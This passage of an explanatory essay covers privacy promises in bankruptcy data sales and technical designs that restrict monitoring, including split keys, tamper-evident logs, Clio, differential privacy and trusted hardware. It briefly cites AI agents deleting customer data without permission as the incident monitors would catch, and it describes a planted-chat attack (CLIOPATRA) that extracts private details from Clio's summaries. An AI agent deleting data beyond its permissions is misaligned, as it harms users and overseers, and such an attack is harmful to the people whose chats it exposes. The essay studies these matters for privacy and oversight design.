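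### What bankruptcy law does with a privacy promise

American bankruptcy law requires closer scrutiny of a sale that would break the seller's privacy promise. The rule originated with the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop that had said it would "never" sell customers' data and then tried to sell the names, addresses and birthdays of children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued to stop the sale, then settled and allowed one on conditions. In 2005 Congress created the consumer privacy ombudsman, an expert who advises the court. A judge must order the appointment of one if a sale would violate the seller's privacy policy, and may do so in other cases. The ombudsman's report does not bind the judge, who can approve the sale on any conditions the judge considers appropriate.

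These experts have limited influence, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a note in the Harvard Law Review. In one set of cases, the median ombudsman spent about 30 hours on the job, and many reports copied large parts of earlier ones. Stronger conditions also lower the sale price. When the bookseller Borders failed, its ombudsman wanted customers to agree before certain data went to Barnes & Noble. Barnes & Noble replied that most customers would not answer, and that this would destroy the value of the deal.

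Character.AI argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman. By 18 November, at the states' urging, the court had ordered an appointment (Nguyen (2026), in *Keeping Kids Safe*). The company's standard contract for bidders contained none of the nine conditions the states wanted, so any such protection would have to come from elsewhere, such as the order approving the sale (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

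The 2025 sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe shows that a privacy promise can remain in force after a change of owner. Since 2007, every version of the company's privacy statement had said that a buyer might acquire customers' data but would be bound by the statement. The winning bidder, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder had set up, agreed to keep the policy, including customers' right to delete their data, and accepted limits on reselling the business. An ombudsman in the case was not certain that the sale complied with the company's privacy promises, and recommended asking each customer for consent. The judge approved the sale without requiring this (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *In re 23andMe Holding Co*).

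About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts after the bankruptcy filing, before the judge ruled. Some 13 million remained by the time of the hearing, so roughly one customer in eight had left. Deletion protected them better than any condition on the sale could, because they no longer had to trust the buyer. But they had to hear the news and act within three months. Someone who had died or forgotten an old account could not, so the ombudsman also suggested deleting accounts that nobody had used for years.

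Character.AI is leaving its younger users' accounts out of the sale, which gives them a similar protection without having to act. The company can exclude only users it knows to be minors, so it may treat a 14-year-old who registered with a false birth date as an adult.

Excluding the chats from the sale also would not remove them from the models, which the buyer would get too. Character.AI has said that it trains its models on users' conversations, and models can sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. The attorneys general therefore asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive chats as well. There is a precedent in the FTC's case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which ended in 2022 with an order to destroy data the company had collected from young children through its Kurbo programme, along with any models built on those data. Jones notes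 that Character.AI told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from. If those records are good enough, the court could identify which models were trained on children's chats before approving a sale.

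## Technical designs that restrict what monitoring can reveal

OpenAI and Character.AI could lose control of their users' chats because they stored the chats in a form people could read. Engineers can sometimes build a system whose operator has no readable records or cannot open them alone. The operator's promise about how it will use the records then matters less, because it is difficult or impossible to break. But every such design still requires trust in somebody, usually whoever writes and updates the software.

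### Contact tracing without a central record

In 2020 Apple and Google added a form of contact tracing to their phones without giving health authorities a list of who had met whom. Their system, exposure notification, closely resembles DP3T, a protocol that *Designing for data protection* (Marelli, 2024) explains. Each phone generates a new random number about every 15 minutes and broadcasts it over Bluetooth. Nearby phones store the numbers they receive, ignoring signals too weak to suggest close contact. When someone tests positive, the health authority authorises that person's phone to upload the numbers it broadcast while they were contagious. A server publishes these numbers, and every phone downloads them and compares them with the numbers it has stored. If the matches suggest long enough contact at close range, the phone warns its owner.

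The server never receives anyone's name, location or contacts. If police demanded its records, as Singapore's police could with TraceTogether, they would get random numbers that every phone had already downloaded.

Marelli calls this technical purpose limitation, meaning that the system as a whole can serve only its stated purpose. It was possible because the purpose was so narrow. Health authorities could warn contacts, but they could not use the system to trace an infection back to its source, study how the virus spread, or check that people stayed in quarantine. These were real losses. Tracing backwards, for example, can uncover a party where many people caught the virus. Germany's Luca system had the broader purpose of giving health authorities the names and phone numbers of people who had visited the same place as an infected person, and police used its data despite the safeguards.

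Users of exposure notification still have to trust Apple and Google, because a software update could change what a phone sends. Someone with Bluetooth receivers in many places could also track infected people once the server published their numbers. Police who unlocked two people's phones could in principle compare the stored numbers to see whether those people had met.

Much monitoring cannot work this way. A company whose AI agent has deleted customer data needs a log of what happened, and the agent's user should not be the only person who has it.

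### Locks on stored records

After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, a National Research Council committee examined how technology could control the use of data that intelligence agencies had already collected. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), its report, describes a database that people can reach only through a program called a guard. The guard checks queries against the rules, blocks any that break them, and records all queries and their results in a protected log. The agency could publish the rules and the software while keeping the queries secret. The committee also advised testing the guard by sending it forbidden queries.

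A guard can restrict access by purpose. At a company that uses AI agents, it could let the safety team read a log that belongs to a registered incident, but refuse the same log to a manager writing appraisals. However, it cannot control what people do with a log after reading it. The National Research Council concluded that only the threat of punishment deters misuse by authorised people. It added that such controls mainly restrain ordinary analysts, and that detecting misuse by those in charge requires several independent audits.

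Splitting the encryption key can also restrain the people in charge. Suppose a company encrypts its logs with the key 7341 (real keys are far longer). It gives its works council a random number, 2958, and keeps only the difference, 4383. Neither side can work out the key from its own number, but adding the two numbers gives the key. The works council could then contribute its number after a serious incident and refuse when a manager wants to compare employees. Other schemes let any two of three parties open the records, so losing one number does not lock them permanently. None of these schemes works if the company secretly keeps the whole key or an unencrypted copy of the logs.

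Another option is to leave different parts of the data with different organisations, such as telephone companies, and make the agency query each of them. An organisation that misbehaves exposes only its own part. But searches become slower, and an intruder has more places to attack.

A tamper-evident log makes it hard to erase or alter the record of a search. Each entry includes a short code, or fingerprint, that the software calculates from the previous entry. If an administrator alters Monday's entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in Tuesday's. The administrator could recalculate every later fingerprint, so an outsider, such as a union, should receive the latest one each evening. This reveals changes to the log, but not searches that were never logged, like those the FBI's staff made with the filter.

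### What deletion saves

Automatic deletion limits the damage when the other controls fail. If an employer stores 10,000 records a day and later lets managers read them, the managers gain access to 300,000 existing records if the employer keeps records for 30 days, but only 70,000 if it keeps them for seven.

Advance notice makes short retention more useful. If the employer has to announce a week ahead that managers will gain access, seven-day deletion will have removed every record from before the announcement by the time they do. With 30-day retention, 230,000 of those records would remain. This protection requires that the employer be unable to suspend deletion during that week, and a court could still order a suspension, as one did with OpenAI.

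Deleting a file may leave copies on backup disks. A more reliable method is to encrypt each day's records with a separate key and destroy that key on schedule, which makes every copy unreadable at once.

Old records are also becoming more tempting to misuse, because AI has made them cheap to read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Clio* that Anthropic's tool for analysing Claude users' chats could process 100,000 of them for about $49. At that price, the employer could analyse all 300,000 records for about $146, while a person spending two minutes on each would need 10,000 hours. Many archives were once fairly safe because nobody had time to read them. In the earlier inequality, cheap analysis raises the gain *B* from breaking an old promise, even if the penalty and the chance of detection stay the same.

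### A monitor that reports only an answer

AI analysis can also protect people if a model reads the records instead of a person and reports only what the purpose requires. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structured transparency" for systems that enforce limits on who can learn what, when they can learn it, and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate whether a bag contains a bomb without revealing what else is in it.

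It is hard to share one fact without sharing others, as when a guard who opens a bag also sees its owner's medicines and letters. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. They also describe a copy problem, where people who receive information can usually do what they like with it. Appointing an overseer creates a third problem, recursive oversight, because the overseer sees everything and needs watching too.

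They divide a solution into five parts. The table applies them to a company that monitors its staff's AI agents for unauthorised deletions.

| Part | What it would mean for the company |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody can read the logs while the monitor processes them |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work out from an alert what else the employee asked the agent |
| Input verification | The logs come from the real agents, and nobody has removed entries |
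| Output verification | Outsiders can confirm that the monitor ran the agreed analysis |
| Flow governance | The company cannot change the analysis without the consent of others with a stake in it |

The monitor might release only a session number and the words "unauthorised deletion". Investigators would need the full log of that session to find the cause, so the company could lock it with a split key and delete the logs of unflagged sessions. OpenAI's monitor flagged fewer than one session in 10,000, and at that rate the company could delete more than 99.99% of its logs immediately. But nobody could then check what the monitor had missed. Keeping a small random sample of the unflagged logs, locked the same way, would help, though the people in it would lose some privacy.

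### How much Clio leaks

Clio partly restricts what monitoring can reveal. When Anthropic uses it for research, a model summarises each chat and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries and drops groups with too few chats or accounts. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts can learn, for example, that many people ask for help with job applications, without seeing the applications.

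Tamkin and colleagues tested how well Clio removes private information from 5,000 chats. A language model acting as an auditor found private information in about 10% of the original chats, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. The auditor had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test examples. The result suggests that accidental leaks are rare, but it does not show how well Clio would withstand a deliberate attack.

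In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio, using 100 invented medical chats mixed with real public ones. The attacker could add chats and knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attack identified the target's illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious version answered only when it was certain. With 100,000 chats in the system and five known symptoms, it identified the illness of 2% of the targets and was never wrong. The researchers also tested Clio's final privacy check separately and found that it missed major leaks.

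Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each, and gave them only grouped results. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from these results and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The team did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size.

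Anthropic considers an attack with planted chats possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know when a study was sampling chats or what its research question was. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers, or people they know, might know this. The danger to most users is probably small, since the target's chat also has to be in the random sample. If a study sampled one chat in 10,000, the attacker would nearly always find nothing. But this protection depends on how Anthropic runs its studies and could weaken as the company admits more researchers.

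The audit also did not cover Anthropic's own use of Clio. For safety investigations, Anthropic keeps the small groups, skips the final check and can trace results back to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see the results. It has used this version to find and ban a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. The exception shows that Anthropic can switch off Clio's privacy protections, although it has a good reason to do so here, because the research version cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse.

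Restricting people to grouped results also makes errors harder to notice. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) explains that the model's answers depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, and that nobody can compare the answers with the chats. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will name a problem even where there was none. An employer that asked about its staff this way could form a false impression that neither it nor the staff could check.

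### A mathematical limit on leakage

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), who work at Google, built a similar tool, *Urania*, whose guarantee does not. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published result depends very little on any one record. Let *M* be the analysis, and let *x* and *x′* be two collections of chats that are identical except that one contains an extra chat. For any set of possible results *E*, the analysis must satisfy

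Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + *δ*.

A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. Suppose *δ* is negligible and an embarrassing result would appear 10% of the time without a certain person's chat. Adding the chat can raise this to at most about 11% if *ε* is 0.1, or about 27% if *ε* is 1.

Urania adds noise when it groups the chats and when it counts them, and it skips groups that seem too small. A model then reads a sample of chats from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords per chat from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the group's description using only the most common keywords. The model isn't given any chats when it writes the description, so it can't repeat details from them, such as someone's medical history.

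In Google's tests, evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection, despite the noise Urania adds, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that used Urania on real users' requests for images. Other tools now offer the same kind of privacy guarantee, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five of them.

The guarantee covers each chat separately, so for someone with 20 chats, an *ε* of 0.1 can add up to 2, and the 10% chance could then rise to 74%. Differential privacy also hides individual cases, which many monitors need to find. It can help a company learn how often its agents exceed their permissions, but not which agent did so last night. And it protects only the published results, so whoever runs the analysis may still be able to read the chats.

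### Hardware that proves which software is running

Google has also built a system meant to keep the raw data from Google itself. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*. It relies on trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer's processor. The processor encrypts the memory inside so that the computer's operator cannot read it. The processor also issues a signed statement identifying the software running there, and another device can check that statement.

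Google has used the system to learn what people record with its Recorder app:

1. The phone encrypts the data and attaches a policy that lists which programs may process them and how much noise the results must contain.
2. Before uploading, it checks that a public log contains both the policy and the software that manages the keys.
3. The key manager, which runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs on the policy's list.
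4. Inside sealed hardware, a language model sorts each transcript by topic.
5. The system adds noise to the totals and releases only those.

The source code is public, so outsiders can check what the approved programs do. Because each upload carries its own policy, Google cannot later loosen the rule for data it has already received. This restriction answers Simmons's worry about archives better than most laws do, since a legislature can usually open old records along with new ones. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google was using a related system to train the models behind its Android keyboard.

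Users still have to trust processor makers such as AMD and Intel not to collude with Google, and the software on their phones not to send a second copy elsewhere. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might learn something from the length of the encrypted data or from how long the programs take to run. Outsiders also cannot verify that the system deletes data on time, because the key manager relies on a clock that Google controls. Google has some reason to keep the clock accurate, since phones won't upload data if it is badly wrong. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes another design, which combines sealed hardware with cryptography to reduce how much users must trust any one party.

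### Who can change the question

The policy in Google's system does not fix what the language model looks for. Google supplies the model's instructions when the program runs, so it could switch from asking about a recording's topic to asking about the speaker's politics. The noise would still protect individuals, but a monitor that flags individual employees cannot add such noise. Its owner could replace "Did the agent delete files without permission?" with "Does this employee support a strike?" and get a list of likely strikers, even if the monitor still returned only yes or no and kept nothing.

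In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to its cloud storage, a plan it later dropped. Supporters of such scanning point out that little or no information leaves the phone unless the scan finds a match. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* that the scans could fail, that people could evade or abuse them, and that running them on the user's own device did not make them safe. Whoever controls the list of forbidden images could add a protest poster to it, and the phone's owner would see no difference.

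This is a serious objection to any monitor whose owner can change the question alone and in secret. One remedy is to publish the exact question in the same public log as the software and have devices refuse to upload anything unless the question appears there. Another is to require several parties to approve a new question, which Trask and colleagues call flow governance. A works council that holds part of the key could withhold its part until it has read the new wording.

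Both remedies slow improvements to the monitor. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions many times over several weeks, and a company that needed consent for every revision might be late to notice a new kind of failure. It would also be tempted to get a single approval for a vague question, such as "Did anything unusual happen?", which would allow almost any use. A better compromise is to let the company experiment freely on invented or public logs and require consent only before it uses a question on real ones. The works council could run the proposed question on the same test logs to see what it flags. Anthropic's outside researchers similarly tested their questions on public chats, but some of those questions gave misleading results on real Claude conversations.

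Shared consent offers little protection if the other parties depend on the company. A contractor that wants its contract renewed has less reason to refuse a new question than a works council does. A legislature could also order all the parties to accept a new question. But if the hardware works as intended, the order would apply only to later records, because earlier ones would already have been deleted or would still be bound by the policy under which people supplied them.
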